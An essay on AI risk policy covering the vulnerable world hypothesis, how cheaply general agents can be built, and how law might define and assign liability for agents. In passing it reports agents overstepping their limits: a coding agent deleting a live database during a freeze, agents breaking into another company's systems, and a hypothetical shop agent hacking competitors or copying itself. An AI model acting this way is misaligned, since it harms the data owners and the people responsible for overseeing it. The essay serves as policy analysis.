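The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Many people in technology say that guns, germs, computer hacking and other technologies are giving individuals more power to do harm, but he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He quotes Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could two thousand years ago. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large teams to support them. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

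This is good evidence against the popular claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable in this way. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, who is asking about technologies that nobody has invented. A reader commenting on Hanson's post also pointed out that comparing lethality per dollar omits theft, since a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build. That omission is serious for AI because copying an expensive model costs almost nothing.

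In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen explains why a smooth record may not be reassuring. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could start a fire that might consume everything in its path. (Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.) Before that fire, a plot of past damage by small groups on the planet would have shown no trend.

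Nielsen calls such cheap and easy methods of destruction "recipes for ruin". He takes the possibility seriously without claiming that any exist, and says that the vulnerable world hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense. It covers every technology that people might ever develop, and the danger of each depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire, for example, is less of a threat to a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings. By the same reasoning, whether general agents are a black ball depends on what defenses they would meet.

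Hanson also worries that policy built on unlikely disasters would go wrong, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some extreme scenarios call for more government and others for less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He mentions the poor official response to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology, a field that Drexler helped to make famous. Bostrom's best reply is that his argument gives one reason for stronger institutions, weighted by the probability that the hypothesis is true, and leaves the final balance open. But he says almost nothing about the drawbacks, because he considers them well known. Hanson answers that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should also look for new dangers in it.

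Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that fast and open progress may be safer than restraint. Speeding up research brings distant inventions forward by more than near ones. If a dangerous technology is ten years away and its antidote is twenty, doubling the pace means they arrive in five and ten years, so the period of exposure shrinks from ten years to five. At an annual risk of 5%, the chance of disaster during that period falls from 40% to 23%. The argument works best when the antidote is purely technical, because faster research doesn't speed up the negotiations needed for a defense that relies on inspectors in rival countries.

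Tabarrok also points out that restrictions constrain the wrong people. If governments banned a cheaper way of enriching uranium, companies making fuel for power stations would obey, while North Korea might carry on. A ban on general agents could likewise stop cautious laboratories while reckless ones continued. This is a strong objection to a partial ban and a reason to make the rules close to universal. The objection is weaker if accidents at leading laboratories are a large part of the danger, because those laboratories are the most likely to comply.

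### The danger of lasting tyranny

The most serious objection is that the remedies could be as bad as the dangers they are meant to prevent. Tabarrok points out that many of the deadliest events in history were governments killing or starving people within their own borders. A world government with perfect surveillance would have to stay in power to do its job, and he expects it to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress any invention that might shift power to somebody else. People who wanted power for other reasons would try to take it over. The government could also misuse the advanced AI that its surveillance depended on, which would bring back the original danger.

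People have survived tyrannies by leaving, by getting help from abroad, or by waiting for the regime to fall. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people harmed by a world government would have nowhere to go. It adds that voters, who already know little about national policy, would be even less able to supervise a world government. Bostrom accepts much of this. He says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good.

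Bostrom gives three replies. First, the hypothesis supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, along with enough global governance to prevent the worst disasters. Second, a system that well-meaning people design in calm times might prevent a cruder one that frightened governments would build after a catastrophe. Third, the designers could require several independent parties to approve the system's operation, and let each official see only the information needed for a particular decision.

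The first reply is the weakest, because cameras that can find a bomb-maker can also find a dissident, and a law limiting their use lasts only while the government upholds it. The second is plausible, but Bostrom concedes that even a system that worked as intended might inspire copies without the same democratic safeguards. Dividing control is more promising. Nielsen develops a similar idea, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. Such a system would have very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats while preserving liberties at least as good as those people enjoy now. He is encouraged that existing surveillance has had so little outside oversight or competition, because this means many obvious improvements are untried. But he offers no design and is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's version.

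AI services would suit such a design better than human watchers do. One service could examine the raw data and report only signs of a few forbidden acts. Other services, from providers with different interests, could check that it reported nothing else. The watchers would then have less information to abuse. But someone would still decide which acts to forbid, and a government that controlled all the providers could change the list.

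Universal surveillance risks ending in tyranny, and the case for accepting that risk weakens as protective services improve. Suppose that a permanent world tyranny would be as bad as the devastation that surveillance is meant to prevent. Surveillance is then worth having only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. If protective services had already brought the chance of devastation down to 5%, a surveillance system with a 10% chance of ending in tyranny would not be worth having, even if it prevented all devastation. If the chance of devastation were 40%, the same system might be worth having. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

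## How many actors could build a general agent, and how fast is the number growing?

How much surveillance a government would need depends partly on how many people could build a general agent. That number varies with how capable the agent has to be. A hobbyist can already put a downloaded model in a scaffold and give it an open-ended goal, but that agent would probably achieve little. The risk depends on how many actors can build an agent with whatever level of ability turns out to be dangerous.

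Actors could obtain a general agent in four ways: training a frontier model, matching a capability level that somebody else reached earlier, adapting an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify), or stealing the weights of a model that its developer keeps private.

### What each route costs

Developers rarely publish the cost of their newest models, but older figures allow a rough estimate. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Its figure for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is about 24 times as large, though Epoch labels it speculative. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the Grok 4 run cost a little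 over $1 billion. A company that wants to own the machines needs far more, perhaps $30 billion for a data center that draws a gigawatt.

Very few actors can pay that. By May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had models scoring at least 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Including xAI, that makes about five companies, all American. Some governments could also afford to join them.

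Reproducing an older level of ability is much cheaper. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $10 million by the same method, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have trained models of similar size and ability. Hundreds of companies and most governments could find $10 million, but far fewer have the engineers, so a reasonable guess is that a few dozen actors could train such a model.

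Someone who adapts an open-weight model pays for none of this. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. Further training for long, open-ended work would cost more, and so would running thousands of copies. Even so, many thousands of people could afford to build something this way, and its danger would depend mainly on how capable the downloaded model was.

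The cost of stealing a model depends on the victim's security and has little to do with what the model cost to train. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, but they don't estimate what a theft would cost. Stealing a billion-dollar model with poor security might cost less than reproducing a ten-million-dollar one. Better AI may also make theft cheaper, since attacking corporate networks is one of the tasks AISI tests. A thief who keeps the weights adds one capable actor, but a thief who publishes them has the same effect as an open release.

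About five actors, then, have a model at today's frontier, plus anyone who has stolen one. Models at the level of a year ago may be in the hands of a few dozen developers and a very large number of downloaders. As a given level of ability ages, it spreads from the smaller group to the larger one.

### More actors catch up while the leaders move ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe this movement with a simple model. Money buys computing, and computing buys performance, so

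performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h is the amount of computing that a given sum buys and f_a is the performance that a given amount of computing yields. Both improve over time, as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. The result is an *access effect*, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, and a *performance effect*, in which a given budget buys better performance each year.

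The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

The performance effect explains why the leaders don't necessarily lose their position. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, an ability that none of them could produce before comes within reach of the large investor first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has developed better abilities. In practice the leaders also keep raising their budgets. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has recently grown by a factor of about five each year, far more than cheaper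 chips alone would provide.

The leaders' advantage can disappear if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing more. If some dangerous task has a similar ceiling, everyone who reaches it will do the task about equally well.

### How fast does the cost fall?

Researchers disagree by a factor of about twenty over how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. The most established estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits statistical models to the performance of language models from 2012 to 2023, accounting for their size and the amount of training data. In its preferred statistical model, the required computing halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months,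 or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and leaves out the later stages that contribute much of what makes current models useful.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, placing models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty. Any one benchmark stops distinguishing between models as they approach perfect scores, but the common scale makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The paper's estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. Sixfold a year is a reasonable middle case, and is near the fast end of the 2024 interval.

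The fastest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median decline in the compute needed is 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights the writer chose by judgment, gives about 60-fold. The writer's forecast for the next year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, which includes almost every other estimate.

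That analysis measures *catch-up* progress, the falling cost of reaching a level that somebody has already reached. This is the right measure for counting new actors. Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, seems to agree that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

But 60-fold may be too high. Newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data. Models that reason at length do more of their computing when they answer, so counting only training understates how much they use. The trend line is also distorted when the first model to reach a level is inefficient, because that model always counts. In July 2025, for example, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored within two points of Grok 4 on Epoch's index with about a hundredth of the estimated computing. Grok 4 came out the same month, so progress over time can't explain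 the difference.

If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost $1 million after ln(100)/ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years to $1 million, chip prices fixed | Years if computing per dollar also doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 |

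The 80% interval in the MIRI analysis runs from about ten months to more than six and a half years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a developer who can't get the data won't benefit from the full decline.

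Small developers may also gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past gain to two changes. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its benefit grows with the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from chips. An earlier estimate put the overall saving at 22,000-fold. The lower figure is reassuring about students with one computer, but not about a company planning a run like Kimi K2.5's, which used more than a hundred million times as many operations. The reliance on a few large changes also makes the smooth curves in the table suspect, because one new design could bring several years' decline at once.

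### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight lag avoids most of this uncertainty because it measures how long it takes for people to get a capability for free. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months. For the period from January 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index.

In cybersecurity the lag is somewhat longer. AISI gave models 70 separate tasks, from novice to expert level, and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In one of its longer tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The equivalent lag through most of 2025 was six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight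 models* put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the cyber lag may have stopped shrinking.

*How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. But private testers may run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance, which would make the lag look larger than it is. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives about eight, so four to eight months is a fair summary.

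Open models have also become useful for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that hardly anyone did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Running the largest open models still takes powerful hardware, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

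The lag between closed and open models could lengthen. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

### Training across scattered computers

Frontier developers are easy to count because AI chips are concentrated, but training across scattered chips could change that. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large firms that link several of their own data centers from communities that train a model over the internet. Only the communities would add new actors, since the firms already count as capable. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to enlarge their single sites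 first.

Their main difficulty is slow connections. Computers that train a model together normally exchange updates after every small batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home connections would take 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo lets each computer take up to 500 steps by itself before exchanging updates, with only a small loss of performance. The loss grows with the number of participants. Eight participants waste about a third of their computing, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 would need six times as much computing as a single site.

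*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run so far. Anyone could join, and the finished model is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers. In his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026), Jack Clark compares it to a good model from 2023 or 2024. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion units of text, which implies roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of Epoch's figure for Grok 4. The run had only about 20 participants, each using eight of Nvidia's data-center chips rather than a home computer.

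Epoch found that scattered training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If scattered and frontier runs both kept growing at their current rates, scattered training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that it will. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have trained a model of GPT-4's size in 100 days, but frontier training runs are now much larger. In late 2025 the world had AI computing equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia chip), and the largest single site had less than 2% of it. But Pilz and colleagues think a few cloud providers own a large share of all AI computing, and volunteer projects could use those chips only if the providers agreed to lend them.

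Scattered computers are better suited to post-training than to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task, which many machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes such runs, used more than 800 nodes to post-train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A group that wanted an agent could therefore download a model to avoid the expensive pretraining stage, then share the work of training it for long tasks.

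### Is it enough for the defenders to stay ahead?

The spread of older capabilities may seem harmless if the leaders always have better AI than everybody else. Drexler's defense relies on such a lead. Pilz and colleagues similarly suggest that large developers could use their newest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, where the models are about equally good, the defenders could run many more copies.

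This works where the two sides compete directly and the stronger one wins. For example, an agent trying to corner a financial market would have to outdo every other trader's AI, so its ability relative to theirs would matter much more than its score on any test.

Other harms depend on absolute ability. If a model can design a dangerous pathogen, a somewhat better model may still be unable to find a cure. Defenders also need time to act on what they know. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. More intelligence wouldn't have helped the defenders, who had already fixed the flaws and needed to deliver the updates faster.

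The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers a similar dispute. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. A critic replied that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

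Delangue is probably right about well-run technology companies, but his critic is probably right about most other institutions. The open-weight lag gives defenders four to eight months between a capability's first appearance and the point when anyone can download it. That may be long enough to repair a browser, but it is far too short to replace the software in every hospital or build a worldwide surveillance system. For slow defenders, the absolute ability of open-weight models matters more than how far they trail the leaders.

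The leaders also keep their advantage only if they can safely use their best models. Pilz and colleagues point out that if advanced models are hard to control, nobody can rely on them for defense. A careful laboratory might then refuse to deploy such a model because of the danger, while falling costs still allowed less careful developers to build one.

### How long could a restriction hold?

Suppose inspectors can reliably find any training run that costs more than $1 million, but nothing smaller. A ban on a capability that costs $100 million today would then work for the periods shown in the table, which range from one to about four years. To keep the ban working after that, inspectors would have to find smaller runs. Each tenfold reduction in the cost of the smallest run they can find would extend the ban by about two years if training costs fall threefold a year, but by only ten months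 if they fall 16-fold.

A restriction might slow the decline itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of computing to develop and test. A ban on large runs could therefore stop new methods from being developed, and developers who learn from the leaders' models would have nothing new to copy. But already published methods would keep spreading, and chips would keep getting cheaper.

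A pause by the leaders alone would be much shorter. Developers four to eight months behind would catch up with the frontier in roughly that time if they kept their pace. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and they think even that might not achieve full control.

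None of these periods applies once somebody has published the weights. Anyone can then copy the model to a private machine, and a ban on training can't prevent that. A restriction on general agents would have to cover publication as well as training, and take effect before an open-weight model reached the dangerous level. The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, so if the rules bound only American laboratories, the number of capable actors would depend largely on decisions made in China.

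## Where could the law draw a line between a service and an agent?

A ban on general agents has to specify which systems it covers, and few laws did so in 2026. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret legislation, assumes that AI has no single correct definition and that the choice of wording affects a law's scope and enforcement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the draft technical standards that accompany it define "agent".

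In 2026, California considered Senate Bill 1106, which would have defined "agentic artificial intelligence" and required state officials to include it in a risk analysis and an inventory. No organization registered opposition, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists the bill as held in committee. Lawmakers sent the governor more than twenty other AI bills, with restrictions for particular sectors (Miller, *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, 2026).

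### A coding service in five stages

Suppose the owner of an online shop pays for a service that writes code. At first she describes what she needs, reads the code it returns and installs it herself. Then she makes four changes. She writes a short script that runs the code on a sealed test machine, sends any error messages back to the model and asks it to try again until the code works (the loop). She adds a file in which the model keeps notes from one job to the next (memory). She gives the system a payment card and the passwords to her live website and cloud account (credentials). Finally, she tells it to keep the shop running and increase its profits, with no end date (the standing goal).

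The model is the same file at every stage, and the company that sells the service may not know about the changes. In Drexler's terms, the system is still a service after the first three changes because each job ends, although the passwords let it do more damage. The standing goal makes it an agent, and it becomes a general agent as it pursues that goal beyond programming into advertising, pricing and hiring. A legal test based on Drexler's distinction would therefore trigger at the last stage, while most available tests trigger much earlier.

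### How the system is built

The June version of the California bill covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning systems whose output depends partly on chance, as a language model's does. An inspector would check this by reading the technical documents. *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports an objection from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The group argues that the word describes today's language models but would exempt agents that work differently and may be just as dangerous, and that officials would have to prove how stochastic a system was. The analysis favors definitions based on what a system does. The July text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), moved toward such a definition by covering systems that can break goals into tasks, adjust to results without waiting for the user, and act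 in the world.

The advocacy group's own wording required "multiple coordinated AI agents", which would leave out the shop owner, who has only one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that studies economic policy, made a similar distinction in February 2026. It said an AI agent uses tools to achieve specific goals, while "agentic AI" generally consists of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. A law that copied the second description would miss a very capable agent working alone.

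Tests of design are more promising as a way to certify safer systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that is non-agentic by design. It would help people understand the world without pursuing goals in it. They also suggest using it as a guardrail against agents that other people build, which would suit the services defense. But even if this system were certified and only answered questions, the shop owner could put it in her loop, where her script would repeatedly ask which command would most increase her profits and then carry out the answers.

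In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) considers two ways to make general AI systems harder to turn into autonomous agents. Developers could train models with weak planning ability, or build question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. He concedes that it may be hard to create an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

### What the system can do

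Aguirre bases his own test on ability. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it works across a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't deliberately trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but narrow.

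The obligations increase with the number of strong properties. A developer whose system has two of them would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. If the system has all three, the developer would need official approval before training it. Before releasing it, the developer would have to guarantee limits on harm and include an off switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre adds a cap on computing as a backstop.

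His definition of autonomy includes any system that "can easily be made to perform" such tasks. An inspector therefore has to put the model in a loop, give it tools and see how far it gets, as well as examine the product as sold. This closes an obvious loophole, but it also means that the strictest licensed category could apply from the first stage of the example, when the model is still returning code for the shop owner to read, because a leading coding model of 2026 needs only a short script to start working by itself.

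That is awkward for Drexler, whose updated strategy relies on general models doing bounded jobs. If regulators treated every such model as an agent, they would burden the services that are supposed to make agents unnecessary. The test would also miss narrow systems and abilities that appear only after further training or with a better scaffold. Aguirre would make exceptions for some narrow systems. For example, he would probably put an expert virology AI in a higher category even if it were narrow and passive.

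### How much freedom people give it

A permissions test covers the accounts, tools and money a system can use, and when a person has to approve its actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a provider's basic task under the AI Act is to list all of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's autonomy depends on its instructions, its permissions, how its software is isolated and the code that coordinates its work. In the example, the shop owner controls nearly all of these, so an inspector who visited only the AI company would miss them.

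A system's written rules may differ from the access it has. In 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, but the agent evidently still had the access to make them. An inspector should therefore check the passwords a system holds as well as its instructions. That check would still miss an agent that breaks into systems nobody connected to it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It could also wrongly classify ordinary backup software as an agent, because such software may be able to overwrite every file a company owns.

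Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Their scale begins with a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels the model chooses tools and decides whether to continue, and at the top level it writes and runs new code. The scale is a good warning to designers, but its top level would be a poor place for a ban. The coding service reaches that level once the shop owner adds her loop, even though the code runs on a sealed machine and the job ends when the code works. Mitchell and colleagues worry mainly about code that goes beyond constraints set in advance, so an inspector would have to judge how strong those constraints were.

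The EU AI Act also mentions autonomy, but uses the term to separate AI from other software. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which its explanatory text describes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set this threshold very low. A system that waits for a person to type something still qualifies if it produces an output nobody specified exactly, so the coding service qualifies before its customer changes anything.

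According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the existing definitions cover agents, even though agents aren't a separate category. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). Even if the Commission is right, a definition that covers both agents and services can't be used to ban only agents.

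### What it has done, and what its maker intended

An inspector could look at logs and incident reports instead of predicting what a system might do. The shop's agent would then be legal until it did something forbidden, such as renting extra computers to make copies of itself. This test would ban few harmless systems, although an ordinary software bug can look like misconduct. Its great weakness is that a rogue agent's first forbidden act may be irreversible. Records are still useful for systems whose behavior changes after release. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how their behavior drifts.

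European law already considers the maker's intentions. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider states in its instructions and technical documentation, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in a note on the Commission's draft guidelines. Such documents are easy to inspect but also easy to write. A company that sells coding help may never intend to supply an agent, so a test of intent wouldn't apply to it at any stage. The test would apply to the shop owner when she wrote down the standing goal. It would also catch a hobbyist who gave an ambitious goal to a weak model, and miss a company that combined its systems step by step until they amounted to an agent, as in Ngo's scenario.

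The wordings considered here trigger at very different points in the example.

| Wording | First stage covered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | Original service | It produces code that nobody specified exactly |
| Aguirre's three properties | Original service, if the model is a leading one | A short script can make it autonomous |
| Mitchell and colleagues' top level | Loop | The model writes code and the script runs it |
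| California, July text | Loop | The system adjusts to results and executes code |
| California, June text | Credentials | The system must also reach beyond its own network or command line |
| Drexler's distinction | Standing goal | The work no longer ends |

Legislators mostly worry about actions that nobody reviews, but a law closer to Drexler's distinction would target work that has no limit. It could require every grant of access to have an expiry date, a spending limit and a list of permitted systems. The shop owner could then automate her business for a week at a time, and a person would have to renew the permission. This wouldn't guarantee oversight, because she might click "renew" every Sunday without reading anything. But an inspector could check whether the limits were in place, and the law would leave most coding services alone.

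### Which act should the law forbid?

A ban on *developing* agents would stop the danger earliest, and it could cover accidents inside a laboratory. The EU AI Act largely avoids such a ban. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German agency that helps enforce the Act, lists exemptions for private use, for purely military systems, and for research and testing before a system reaches the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the research exemption could cover evaluations before release. But a ban on development would also apply to the shop owner, who developed an agent by writing a short script. It would have to apply abroad too because, as Aguirre notes, developers can generally get around a local ban by moving.

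A ban on *possession* is hard to apply to an agent made of a model, a script and a sentence stating a goal. Each part is harmless enough by itself, and the owner can delete the script in seconds. Such a ban makes more sense for the weights of the most capable models, which are harder to replace.

Rules on *deployment* work best for products that companies sell openly. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a federal bill from Senator Mark Warner that would create a framework for consumer-facing agents. Such a framework could miss an agent that a laboratory keeps for its own research.

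The law could instead restrict *connecting* an agent to live accounts and tools. This usually involves a third party, such as a bank or cloud company, which could refuse long-term access to any system without a named person responsible for it and keep records for inspectors. The restriction would fail if someone used stolen passwords. It may be enough once strong defenses are in place, but during the preparation period governments would also need to control development of the most dangerous systems.

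### Who is liable when the customer assembles the agent?

Suppose the shop's agent breaks into a competitor's computers to increase profits. The agent can't pay damages. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* makes the general point that a company remains responsible for its agent even when the agent acts autonomously. American contract law has recognized "electronic agents" since the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed the program's action. The shop owner would therefore find it hard to get out of a purchase her agent made.

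Liability for damage to strangers is more complicated, because the AI company, the shop owner and perhaps whoever wrote a downloaded script all contributed. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* notes that liability rules usually assume clearly defined roles. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider under the EU AI Act is someone who develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The AI company is the provider of the coding service, but the shop owner may become the provider of the assembled agent.

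CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that obligations can also move to someone who modifies a model, depending on how much they change it and who controls the result. The loop and the passwords don't change the model, so control is the better guide here. California's bill would have missed the shop owner for a different reason. It counted people who substantially modified an AI system as developers only if members of the public would use the result.

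For systems with all three of his properties, Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, provably controllable or passive. A passive system would have to stay passive "even under modest modification". Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence.

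One reason to make the supplier liable too is that the owner may have too little to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 million. If the owner has only $200,000 to lose, her own expected loss is $20, and the threat of a lawsuit will hardly affect her decision. An AI company that could pay the whole $10 billion would, if liable, have a reason to spend up to $1 million preventing the damage, for instance by checking on customers who run its service in long unattended loops.

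This works only while the company hosts the model. A company can't watch what customers do with published weights, so strict liability mainly gives it a reason not to publish them. Aguirre wants open-weight models to meet the safety criteria too. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, either. Aguirre himself says that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and he wants judges to be able to halt dangerous projects before they cause harm.

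### Bright lines, licenses and duties of care

A *bright line* depends on a fact that anyone can check rather than on judgment. For example, a law might bar AI systems from holding payment credentials for more than seven days unless a person renews them. This would ban some harmless systems, and companies would design products that stopped just short of the limit. *Licenses* let officials assess a system's abilities and safeguards before anyone uses it. Licensing is feasible for the companies that train strong models, but not for everyone who can adapt a downloaded one. A *duty of care* requires everyone to take reasonable precautions, and the standard can be lower for a shop than for a frontier laboratory. However, courts usually decide what was reasonable after the damage has happened.

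Aguirre wants governments to define what they prohibit as crisply as possible and to oversee everything else more flexibly. That division would also suit international rules, because inspectors from rival countries could agree on whether a password had expired much more easily than on whether a company had acted reasonably. Within its own borders, each country could license the leading developers and hold their customers to a duty of care.

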